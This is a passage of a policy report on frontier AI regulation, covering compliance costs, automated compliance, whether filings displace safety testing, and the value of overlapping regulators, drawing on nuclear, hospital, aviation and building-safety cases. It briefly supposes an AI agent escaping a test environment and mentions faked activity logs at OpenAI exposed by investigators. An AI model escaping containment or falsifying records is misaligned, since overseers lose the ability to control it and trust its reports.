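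A law's total compliance cost depends heavily on how many firms it covers. O'Keefe and Frazier note that California officially estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy act at about $55 billion. That law covers businesses throughout the economy, so even a modest cost per firm produces a large total. A law covering only frontier AI developers could impose a thousand times more work on each company and still cost far less overall.

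Thresholds protect small firms from the direct costs. When researchers proposed the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, training a model that large cost about $100 million, which only a rich company could afford. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so the same threshold will gradually cover smaller developers. The revenue tests in the three state laws exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties.

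Contracts bring some of the costs back. To document its product, a start-up that builds hiring software on another company's model needs to know how the developer trained and tested that model. Article 25 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will provide, but it exempts most open-source components other than general-purpose models. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that firms building high-risk systems struggle to get compliance information, particularly when they use open-source models.

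Customers ask for information too. If the start-up sells to ten banks, each bank's compliance department may send its own questionnaire. If each one takes 20 hours, the start-up spends 200 hours a year answering similar questions that all stem from one law. Merging laws would not remove this duplication, but a certificate that all ten banks accepted might.

Suppliers in older industries pass on compliance costs in their prices. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements add 23% to the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% to the cost of steel. Renda and colleagues likewise assumed that AI developers would share their compliance costs equally with business users and final customers. A small firm below every regulatory threshold could therefore still pay for compliance through the price of the models it buys.

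Figures from individual small firms should be treated carefully. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Tanenblatt, 2026) describes PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 for each deployment. This example shows how badly a newcomer can misjudge fixed costs. It is weak evidence about AI rules in general, because self-driving vehicles also have to meet road safety rules, and Tanenblatt's law firm, Dentons, sells regulatory advice.

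### Automated compliance

AI may lower these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, expect AI agents to do a growing share of the computer-based work that rules require, quickly and cheaply. They call this automated compliance. The table shows how their argument applies to a frontier developer's duties.

| Duty | What AI can do cheaply | What still needs people or time |
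|---|---|---|
| Following changes in several laws | Reading and comparing the texts | Deciding what an unclear rule means |
| Quarterly summaries and release reports | Drafting and adapting them for each office | Confirming that they are true |
| Adversarial testing | Running automated attacks on a model | Looking for new kinds of risk |
| Incident reports | Collecting logs and drafting the text | Deciding whether to report |
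| Security of model weights | Monitoring networks | Physical security |
| Twenty business days for outside evaluators | Helping to run the tests | The twenty days |

Automation saves the most on administrative cost, because most forms restate information the company already has. Automated testing could also reduce substantive cost. Automation does not shorten waiting periods or remove responsibility for the result. A manager who saves time by signing an AI-drafted summary without checking it takes on a legal risk, because New York can fine the company if the summary misstates a catastrophic risk, and the company cannot shift the blame to the software.

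Some people conclude that consolidation has become less urgent. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Pearl and Healey (2026) use the term "harmonization tax" for the cost of compliance work that does little for security. They still want better cybersecurity rules, but they think AI will remove much of this cost, especially where rules are duplicative or burdensome, and mostly without needing the most advanced models. Their argument is convincing for duplication and differences in format, but weaker for conflicts between rules, which no software can remove, and for different thresholds, where the cost comes from making a legal judgment.

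Automating compliance also introduces errors. Marino and Lane, computer scientists at Cambridge, divide the task between an "Inspector", which checks whether an AI system complies, and a "Mechanic", which repairs it. The Inspector's more dangerous mistake is to pass a system that breaks the rules, because the Mechanic then doesn't repair it. To avoid this, the Inspector needs complete and current information, some of it from outside suppliers whose claims are hard to verify.

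O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws should take effect only once automation has made compliance cheap, a condition they call an automatability trigger. In their example, a law would control the export of models that substantially help untrained people engineer pathogens. It would apply only after the government found an automated test that cost at most $10,000 per model and had error rates of no more than 1%. If companies tested 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, the test would catch almost all ten but could also flag about ten harmless models, so experts would still have to examine every flagged model.

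The trigger would protect small developers from an expensive rule that took effect too early. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tool that makes compliance cheap. The law would then not yet apply when people most needed it. A trigger therefore suits duties whose delay would do little harm, such as detailed reporting formats, better than it suits tests for pathogens.

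If AI makes filings faster to write, governments could also ask for more of them. At four hours each, twelve summary filings a year take a company 48 hours. If AI cut the time to 24 minutes, ten states could each ask for a monthly summary, and the company would still spend 48 hours a year on 120 filings. Officials would have ten times as much to read. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators should use AI as well. That would help officials process the extra filings, but if software writes the summaries and only software reads them, they no longer make anyone at the company or the agency think about the risk.

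## When compliance work displaces safety work

A rule that adds some protection can also take some away if the people who write its filings would otherwise have been looking for dangerous faults. This displacement argument is the main reason to think that consolidating rules could make AI safer as well as cheaper to regulate, but it holds only if several conditions are met at once.

### How displacement would happen

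Suppose a frontier developer has ten specialists who test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Each works 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 16,000 hours. New rules then add 1,000 hours of filings a year.

The filings displace tests only if the specialists write them. If a compliance writer can do four-fifths of the drafting, the specialists lose 200 hours, or 1.25% of their time. If the specialists have to do all the drafting, they lose 6.25%.

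Compliance work displaces safety work only if the company also can't hire enough specialists to do both, and most of the argument depends on this condition. For a rich developer that can find two more specialists next month, the filings cost money but don't stop the tests. If it takes a year to find and train someone who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is really useful, extra money can't make up for the tests missed this year.

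The lost hours must then come out of useful safety work, unless a specialist also helps the product team and can drop that instead. Sensible managers will cut their least useful tests first, so losing 6% of the hours should reduce protection by less than 6%. But if a law requires some of the tests, the team has to keep those and may cut its open-ended search for new risks, which no rule requires.

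Safety staff can miss serious problems even when they have enough hours. Suppose a company's safety committee can read 50 notes a month carefully and receives 50, five of them serious. If new rules raise the total to 500 and the committee picks 50 at random, it will more likely than not miss all five. Sorting the notes by severity would fix much of this if somebody can recognise a serious note quickly. McLaughlin (2018), in *How Regulatory Overload Can Make Americans Less Safe*, compares the problem to a road sign about a minor hazard that distracts a driver long enough to miss a stop light.

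### Safety clutter

Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for work done in the name of safety that does not make operations safer. It grows when two procedures cover the same hazard, when a precaution meant for one job spreads to every job, and when a procedure is more detailed than the task requires. Companies create some of it themselves, which merging laws would not remove.

AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes how this happens on building sites. Some practices rested on assumptions that the evidence did not support, such as the idea that a site's total injury rate indicates its risk of serious injuries. Others were out of date, like a policy that one safety coordinator said "does not match what we actually do now". Requirements were easy to add, especially after an accident, and hard to remove. Companies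 often responded to a serious event with a blanket requirement that also covered work that did not carry the risk.

After an agent escapes from a test environment, an AI developer might require a signed isolation certificate for every test, even a spelling quiz for a model with no tools. Each certificate takes ten minutes, and people soon start signing them without checking. This habit matters more than the lost time, because a signed certificate is no longer good evidence that a dangerous test is isolated.

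In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams explain why people stop looking for hazards when detailed rules come from outside the company. A company that writes its own safety rules can watch how they work and scrap the bad ones. When the rules come from outside, managers start by asking which activities the law covers, and they can no longer change a rule that doesn't fit. They stop feeling that the risk is theirs to manage and comply only with the letter of the rule. Where the rules are long and complex, lawyers tend to overrule the engineers who understand the process.

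This is a literature review commissioned by the Mercatus Center, so it proposes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure its effect. Its only figure on time, that compliance takes up 25% of senior managers' hours, comes from submissions by Australian companies, which had a reason to give a high number.

The review's distinction between kinds of rules is more useful. A goal rule sets an outcome, such as a limit on a factory's mercury emissions. A process rule requires a company to assess its own risks and plan how to control them. An action rule prescribes behaviour, such as wearing a hard hat on site. Hale and colleagues expect the most trouble from action rules, because regulators need so many of them and each has exceptions. California's SB 53 consists largely of process rules, since a developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. If Hale and colleagues are right, the American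 frontier laws should displace fairly little safety work. Small firms find process rules hard to interpret, but the state laws exempt small developers from most of these duties.

### The nuclear regulator's experience

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worried for more than forty years that compliance work can displace safety work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it issued so many requirements that its own officials feared overloading the industry. The NRC's *Briefing on Regulatory Impact Survey Regulations* (1990), a transcript of a meeting between the commissioners and their staff, records that a task force studied the problem between April and July 1981. A survey by senior NRC managers, apparently the same exercise, found that the pace and nature of regulatory actions had created "a potential safety problem". The agency then made it harder for itself to impose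 new requirements on existing plants.

Most of the evidence was opinion. For the 1990 briefing, teams of five or six senior NRC managers had spent a day at each of 13 utilities, at most of them talking to everyone from reactor operators to top executives. Two complaints stood out. Utilities said they gave in to NRC requests that they thought had little safety value, because a refusal might lower the grades the agency gave their plants. They also said the NRC took up so much of their resources that their plants, though not unsafe, might have been safer if managers had been freer to set priorities. Bert Davis, the official who presented the survey, said it was "pretty hard to get examples". The shortage of examples weakens the complaint, though few managers would volunteer to their regulator that they had neglected a repair, even if promised confidentiality.

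The same NRC staff believed that the requirements after Three Mile Island had greatly improved safety, but that some were excessive. McLaughlin writes that growing regulation reduced safety in the nuclear industry, but cites an earlier brief from the same research centre and gives no numbers.

An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985 shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether compliance work displaced safety work. The plant lost all the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, and its steam generators dried out within about 13 minutes. Operators restored the flow perhaps half an hour before the core would have been uncovered. People at the NRC had known that the plant was poorly maintained and its backup feedwater system poorly designed, and they had discussed improving that system for years. The incident could look like a case of displacement because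 it happened after the NRC had made the industry spend billions of dollars on safety, but one enforced requirement to fix the backup system would probably have done more good than a general reduction in paperwork.

The NRC responded by inspecting more closely how plants were run. At one point in 1986 and 1987, nine plants were shut down because the NRC thought they performed too badly, and indicators of near-accidents across the industry improved steadily from about 1985. Thomas Murley, who directed reactor regulation, credited both the regulator and the industry but warned that nobody could prove a one-to-one link. The stricter inspections also took up more of plant managers' time, and the managers' complaints led to the 1990 survey.

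The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of the Cumulative Effects of Regulation Process Changes* (2012) formally defines the problem as one in which companies must implement several complex requirements in a limited time, with limited resources and sometimes too few experts. This can "potentially distract licensee or entity staff from executing other primary duties" that keep a plant safe. Most of the remedies concern timing. The agency now publishes guidance together with each rule, asks companies what other regulatory work they already face, and usually holds a public meeting on start dates before a rule becomes final. Safety and security concerns take priority over concerns about the burden.

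Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Staff Meeting on Cumulative Effects of Regulations* (2013) reported that when the commissioners approved the plan, they told staff to consider how all of the agency's actions together affect companies' ability to focus on "items of greatest safety import". The agency had acknowledged the problem decades earlier, but its staff had declined to put a number on the burden because no method existed for combining hours, costs and schedules into one measure.

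Some of the industry's critics accept the principle too. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), an American advocacy group, wrote to the commissioners that it would "readily concede that misallocation of limited resources can undermine nuclear safety". But it disputed who should decide which work is unimportant. For 11 serious safety findings since 2000, it compared the company's estimate of the added risk with the NRC's. The company's figure was lower every time, ranging from half the NRC's to nearly 800 times smaller. A company allowed to postpone low-risk work will probably use its own estimates. In trials of such a scheme, NRC staff also saw a danger that companies could keep putting off repairs.

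Regulators are short of experts too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cumulative Effects of Non-Regulation* warns that searching old rules for undue burdens could take Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff away from safety problems, at a time when managers already feared they had too few people to apply the lessons of Fukushima quickly.

### Counting the hours in a hospital

Research on hospitals comes closer to a real measurement. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) counts 162 quality measures that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported to government bodies and independent rating organisations in 2018, 101 of them about patient safety. The researchers interviewed the staff involved and estimated the time each step took. They found that preparing and reporting the measures took 108,478 hours, the equivalent of about 54 full-time staff, and cost roughly $5.6 million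 including fees to outside vendors. These figures exclude any work to improve care.

This shows that reporting can take a lot of work, but not that it displaces safety work. The staff cost was about $46 an hour, which suggests that doctors did little of the reporting. If the hospital hired clerks, patients lost only what that money could otherwise have bought, but they lost more if nurses left the wards to do it. The study did not test which happened, or whether publishing the figures made hospitals safer.

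The cost also depended heavily on the format. Measures that the hospital drew from insurance claims cost about $37,600 each per year, while fully electronic ones cost about $1,900. Changing the format could therefore save a great deal without dropping any measures, so a high reporting cost is not in itself a reason to collect less safety information.

### Required safety work that helped

Workplace inspections are a good test of whether enforcing rules can instead improve safety, because some regulators choose their targets at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%, and injury costs fell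 by 26% more. The study found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove firms out of business.

The same three researchers then ran a much larger study and found a smaller effect. They followed 13,251 American workplaces with high injury rates that the federal safety agency had entered in an inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, so chance could explain it. If the effect is real, each inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries over four years and cost the agency about $3,400, which would be a cheap way to prevent injuries even though the reduction is small.

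Surgical checklists show how the same safety measure can have different results. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points in an operation. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* explains that the checklist is meant to get the team talking, including junior staff who might otherwise keep quiet. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared results before and after the change and did not assign hospitals at random, so other improvements may have contributed.

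Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to use a checklist and, from July 2010, required them to publish how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before it adopted the checklist and the other starting three months after. Across the 101 hospitals, each period covered more than 100,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed. The checklist may still have helped, since a real drop of that size would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations, but the effect was far smaller than the one reported in 2009.

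Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, did not believe these figures. He wrote in an editorial, summarised in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, that the most likely reason the checklist had failed to improve outcomes was that it "was not actually used". Observers had seen British teams complete the part before surgery in 55% of operations and the part after surgery in 9%. Leape also thought that three months was too short to see an effect. Doctors who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected more strongly in an article published by Longwoods, a health care publisher, and feared that the study itself could harm patients.

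Urbach and colleagues point out that only programmes with team training or a wider set of safety measures had matched the 2009 results. Training can't fully explain the difference, though, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had run some kind of special programme when they introduced the checklist.

### What separates the cases

Nothing suggests that the Ontario checklist displaced other safety work. It takes little time, and it probably failed because hospitals could report completing it without having the conversation it required. So a rule can fail to improve safety even when it takes little time to follow, and removing duplicated paperwork would not fix such a rule.

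| Case | Who did the extra work | What the authority saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections in California | Inspectors, then employers who fixed hazards | The workplace | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Inspections across the US | Same | The workplace | 3% fewer serious injuries, possibly by chance |
| Checklist in Ontario | Surgical teams | A percentage from each hospital | No clear gain |
| Quality measures at Johns Hopkins | Hospital staff | Reported figures | Effect on patients not measured |
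| Nuclear requirements after 1979 | Plant staff and managers | Plants and documents | Large gains, according to the NRC; distraction, according to utilities |

The inspectors added their own labour and looked directly at the machines, and in the national programme they went to the workplaces with the most injuries. Ontario's ministry received a number that hospitals had an incentive to round up. The nuclear complaints came from companies that had many requirements due at the same time and did not want to offend their regulator. Safety rules therefore seem most likely to help when an outsider examines the hazard itself, and most likely to hurt when scarce staff have to produce many records at once for an authority that sees only the records. This is a reasonable guess and not an established finding, because it rests on a handful of cases from very different industries.

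### Frontier AI companies

No published study seems to have measured how much compliance work displaces safety work at an AI company. Safety staff at AI labs, outside evaluators and regulators do not appear to have published how many hours they spend on filings either. Only one of the three state laws applies so far, so there has been little to measure.

By a rough calculation, the effect seems small in an ordinary year. Under the earlier assumptions about quarterly summaries, writing them and filing them in three states takes 152 hours a year, just under 1% of the ten specialists' time even if they do all of it themselves. If release reports, the European model report and help for the Illinois auditor took another 500 hours, which is a guess, the total would be about 4%. The share would be lower if compliance staff or AI did the drafting.

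Reporting can displace safety work after an incident, because the engineers who can read an agent's logs are also the people who can find out whether other customers' agents are doing the same thing. If eight of them work 12 hours a day for three days, they have 288 hours in total, and 40 hours of help with reports would take about a seventh of that. The company cannot hire anyone useful in three days. These conditions match the limited time and limited expertise in the NRC's definition, and they are a good reason to keep first notices very short, but a weaker reason to drop the fuller report that follows weeks later.

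Computing power is scarce too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes how safety research, work on stronger models and paying customers compete for the same chips. Regulatory filings use almost no computing power, so a developer's commercial work limits safety experiments that need a lot of it far more than filings do. The EU's Code of Practice may even help, because it recommends that testers get enough computing power to do their job.

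The same competition limits what consolidation can achieve, because managers may put any specialist hours freed by consolidation into the next product. The utilities in the nuclear survey said they would use their freedom to improve their plants, but nobody checked whether they did.

The AI duties resemble the older cases to different degrees. Outside evaluators under the Code are closest to the workplace inspectors because they test the model itself with their own staff, although the developer's specialists still have to set up their access. The Illinois auditor will review documents and internal controls, which are one step further from the hazard. A state office that receives the quarterly summaries sees only what the company wrote, much as Ontario's ministry did.

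So far, no report required by the frontier laws is publicly known to have exposed a serious weakness. Investigators invited by OpenAI revealed the faked activity logs at the company, and the answers to the EU AI Office's formal requests are not public. The OpenAI case supports giving outsiders access to the underlying records, but it provides little evidence about the value of a summary that a company writes about itself.

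Once New York's act applies in January 2027, researchers could measure displacement by using timesheets to compare the hours specialists spend running tests at companies above and below the act's revenue threshold, before and after that date. The companies would have to agree to share the data, and those that say the filings take time away from safety work have the most to gain from doing so. There are so few companies that the study could detect only a large effect.

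## One safety regulator or several

Answering to several authorities takes a company more hours than answering to one, and some of those hours may be taken from safety work. But a second authority can notice a fault the first one missed. Merging regulators removes both the extra paperwork and the second check, so the argument for a merger depends on how often the second authority finds such faults.

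### The argument for a second check

The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between government agencies in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau attributes the reliability of airliners to this redundancy, or having more than one way to do each essential job. He thought public administration needed it too. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warns that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". If one office makes every decision, nobody can compare its results with anything else.

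The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an inspector misses 20% of faults. A second inspector, who also misses 20% but works independently, examines the same product and misses a fifth of what the first one missed:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

One inspector misses 20 of every 100 faults, and two together miss four. A third inspector of the same quality would cut that to less than one. Each inspector costs about as much as the last and removes four-fifths of the remaining faults. A government can therefore build a fairly reliable system from several regulators, even though each one is unreliable.

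In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran writes that most scholars have seen duplicate programmes as something to cut. He traces much of the duplication in Washington to congressional committees protecting their own territory, so it would be a coincidence if the overlaps fell where a second check was most useful. He also notes that the engineering argument for redundancy holds only if the parts fail independently.

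### How redundancy fails

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) challenges that condition. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the core of his argument, which describes three ways a backup can make things worse.

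A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats every component of a system at once. Among regulators, it would usually be a shared blind spot. Suppose two inspectors each miss 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses are independent, four faults get past both. Now suppose that ten of the 100 faults leave no trace in the evidence that both inspectors use. Both miss those ten, and each also misses ten of the other 90, so each still misses 20 in total. If their misses among the 90 are independent, both miss 90 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about one. About eleven faults now get past both inspectors instead of four, although neither inspector misses more than before.

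| Who checks | Faults missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One inspector | 20 |
| Two independent inspectors | 4 |
| Two inspectors with the shared blind spot | 11 |
| Ten inspectors with the shared blind spot | 10 |
| Two with the shared blind spot, plus an independent one who misses half of all faults | 6 |

The last two rows matter most for policy. Eight more inspectors who read the same evidence catch about one more fault, while one mediocre inspector with separate evidence catches about five or six. In practice, the size of the blind spot is hard to know. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* and found that engineers generally had difficulty assessing the effect of common-mode failures.

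An added component can also cause a disaster. Sagan gives the example of engines on a jumbo jet, and assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each engine had a 1% chance of failing on a flight. A plane with one engine would then crash on 1% of flights. A second engine would lower this to about 0.8%, but a third would raise it to about 1.2%. Boeing made a similar calculation and put two engines on the 777. For a regulator, the equivalent of an engine fire might be a second copy of a developer's security plans, because it gives hackers another place to steal them from.

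Sagan's second problem is shirking. Unlike engines, people may work less carefully when they know there is a backup. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman guesses that nobody noticed the error partly because there were so many reviewers. If one careful inspector misses 20% of faults, two independent inspectors do worse only if each misses more than about 45%, so slightly less careful work would reduce the benefit of a second check without cancelling it.

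The third problem is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-ring seals in the joint that failed in January 1986. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer had favoured postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. An AI company could make the same mistake by releasing a model after a hurried internal test, assuming that outside evaluators would find anything serious.

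In a reply to Sagan in the same journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) points out that the conclusion depends on how strongly guards are assumed to affect each other. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each colleague. Two guards together then reach 84%, and six provide no protection. Bunn instead assumes that every additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards then reach about 92%, and the total never falls to zero. With a reduction of 5%, five guards reach 99%. Bunn found no public data that could show which version is right, and recommended measuring the effect in mock attacks.

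*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three problems. With common-mode errors, adding guards made the simulated system less secure, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards backfire. A simulation of guards is weak evidence about regulators, but like the arithmetic above, it suggests that shared blind spots deserve the most attention.

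### Two authorities over one hazard

Aviation shows both the value of a second authority and its limits. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. That day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, still saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

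The other authorities were faster, but only by a day or two, and nobody can show that those days saved lives. They acted on less evidence than the FAA eventually had, and their decisions would have been an expensive mistake if the aircraft had been sound. Still, they did not have to defend an earlier certification of their own, and their decisions left the FAA increasingly isolated.

Foreign regulators were much less useful before the 737 MAX crashes, because they had approved the plane in 2017 largely on the strength of the FAA's work. The FAA in turn relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities reported that Boeing's certification documents had not presented the flight-control software involved in the crashes as one complete function. The foreign approvals therefore shared the same gap as the FAA's. The software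 also lacked an independent check, because it acted on a reading from one sensor although the plane carried two. The harm came from too few independent checks, even though several authorities had approved the plane. Europe's regulator later insisted on doing its own review of the repaired design, and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

American chemical plants also answer to two regulators. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and its rules on preventing major chemical accidents date from 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people outside the plant, and issued its own rules in 1996. Congress ordered both sets of rules in a 1990 law. For the most hazardous plants, the required prevention measures are nearly identical, and a company can use one hazard analysis for both agencies. The EPA also requires an estimate of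 how a worst-case release would affect the neighbourhood, which OSHA does not. The overlap costs plants relatively little, and each agency serves a distinct purpose.

Having both OSHA and the EPA regulate chemical safety did not prevent the explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, on 17 April 2013. The EPA knew about the depot because ammonia was stored there, and OSHA had last inspected it in 1985, but neither agency's list of chemicals for its accident-prevention programme included ammonium nitrate. The second list gave no extra protection because it had the same gap, and merging the agencies would have left that gap in a single list. In August 2013 President Obama ordered the agencies to coordinate better, which may help them find such gaps but does not by itself add a chemical to a list.

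### Splitting and merging regulators

Until 2010 a single American agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and enforced drilling safety. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The following January, a presidential commission concluded that the agency's interest in revenue had weakened its attention to safety. The Interior Department had already decided to divide the agency into three, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

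A footnote in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives a hypothetical in which the Coast Guard finds safety violations on a rig that the drilling regulator had missed. The Coast Guard already inspected such rigs, but on the Deepwater Horizon it was responsible for the rig as a vessel, and the disaster began in the well. The two agencies did not check the same hazard, so neither backed up the other.

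The harm here came from one body with conflicting jobs, and splitting it removed the conflict. It is harder to say whether the split made drilling safer. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight; reorganising did not provide the inspectors or expertise the bureau needed.

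Supporters of a single regulator most readily cite the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London on 14 June 2017 after spreading up the tower block's combustible cladding. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, called regulation of the construction industry "too complex and fragmented", according to CIBSE Journal's *Inquiry calls for Building Safety Regulator with teeth*. Three government departments shared responsibility for building rules, fire safety and construction products. Designing Buildings' *Single construction regulator* quotes the inquiry's recommendation for a single independent body, headed by one regulator who would report to one Secretary of State. Parliament had already created a Building Safety Regulator in 2022, but the inquiry thought a single body was still necessary because many functions remained spread across different bodies, according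 to Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report published*.

The inquiry blamed the government's campaign against red tape as well as fragmentation. The campaign had so dominated the housing department that it "ignored, delayed or disregarded" matters affecting the safety of life. After a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people in 2009, a coroner identified the problem and recommended in 2013 that the department review its fire guidance. The department did not have to act on the recommendation, and it had not completed a review before the Grenfell fire.

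The cladding also passed through several checks that rested on the same evidence. The British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, certified the panels, and designers and building inspectors could rely on its certificate. The manufacturer, Arconic, had not shown the board fire tests in which one version of the panel performed badly, so anyone relying on the certificate lacked that information too. A single regulator would also have lacked it, unless it had done its own tests or could compel Arconic to disclose every result.

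The British government has accepted the proposal for a single regulator in principle, but it will not let the regulator test and certify products because, according to its *Progress report May 2026* (2026), this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". A regulator that had certified a panel would have a reason to defend it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The government prefers to license private certifiers and supervise them more strictly. It is also considering a standalone body to investigate serious building incidents, so the merger may be accompanied by a new organisation.

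In January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator moved out of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, as a first step. The UK government reports that since June 2025 approvals of new buildings have risen 28% and decisions have become 15 weeks faster on average. Those gains started before the move and came from a new way of handling applications. They also measure speed, and give little indication of whether the approved buildings are safer.

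England is considering merging patient safety bodies for a different reason. Penny Dash, a doctor and health service manager, reviewed them for the government and reported in July 2025. She found that the system had put considerable resources into safety for relatively small improvements, and that hospitals received too many recommendations from too many organisations. She proposed moving the Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, and having the medicines and devices regulator host the Patient Safety Commissioner, who speaks for patients.

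Some of this would save effort without much loss. If three bodies send a hospital the same advice on hand-washing, it needs only one version. The investigators are a harder case because they do not assign blame and the law protects what staff tell them, which encourages a nurse to describe a mistake frankly. They would need strong guarantees to keep that trust inside an inspectorate that can prosecute hospitals. They might also have to investigate deaths that a CQC inspection should have prevented. Landau's argument applies with some force, because the merger would make patients depend more on the CQC, where Dash's own earlier review, in October 2024, had found significant failings. The best evidence of harm from too many bodies is about wasted attention, and it does not show that an independent investigator made anyone less safe.

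Mergers can also move an overlap without removing it, so a company may still receive two requests after a merger. After September 2001, the United States combined functions from more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued afterwards. The GAO warned in 2009 that the arrangements risked duplicate investigations and could endanger officers.

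### Coordination without a merger

Law professors Freeman and Rossi think the word "redundancy" obscures the differences between several situations. Two agencies may do the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in competition cases. They may do similar jobs for different products, as the two main American food regulators do, with one covering meat and the other most other food. They may have different missions that conflict in one place, as border police and national park managers do. Or each may hold a veto, as when a power line cannot cross federal land until every agency agrees.

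The drawbacks and benefits of overlap depend on its form. When every agency has a veto, projects take longer, but each agency has a real chance to stop a dangerous one. Having two agencies do the same job looks most wasteful, but even then the differences between them can be useful. For example, the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission is more independent of the president.

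Freeman and Rossi prefer coordination to merger in most cases, partly because Congress rarely agrees to a merger. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements or write rules together. Whether an agreement works depends on its terms, as permits for power lines show. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate these permits, and nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 named a lead agency for each type of project, set deadlines and replaced the agencies' separate files with a single record, while all nine agencies kept their powers.

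Courts generally cannot enforce such agreements, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating. Joint rules bind the agencies more firmly, but they made up only 3.9% of American federal rules in 2010. Freeman and Rossi's argument is mostly about how to design coordination. They give good reasons to expect it to keep the benefits of overlap, but they offer little measurement of whether it does.

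### Which AI checks are independent

The useful distinction in these cases is where each authority gets its evidence. Sorting AI checks by the source of their evidence groups them quite differently than sorting them by regulator.

| Check | Source of the evidence | Separate from the developer's own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries to three American states | Developer's text | No |
| Model report to the EU AI Office | Developer's text, plus answers to formal requests | Mostly no |
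| Notified body for AI in medical devices | Manufacturer's technical file | Partly, if it runs extra tests |
| Illinois auditor | Unredacted documents and internal controls | Partly |
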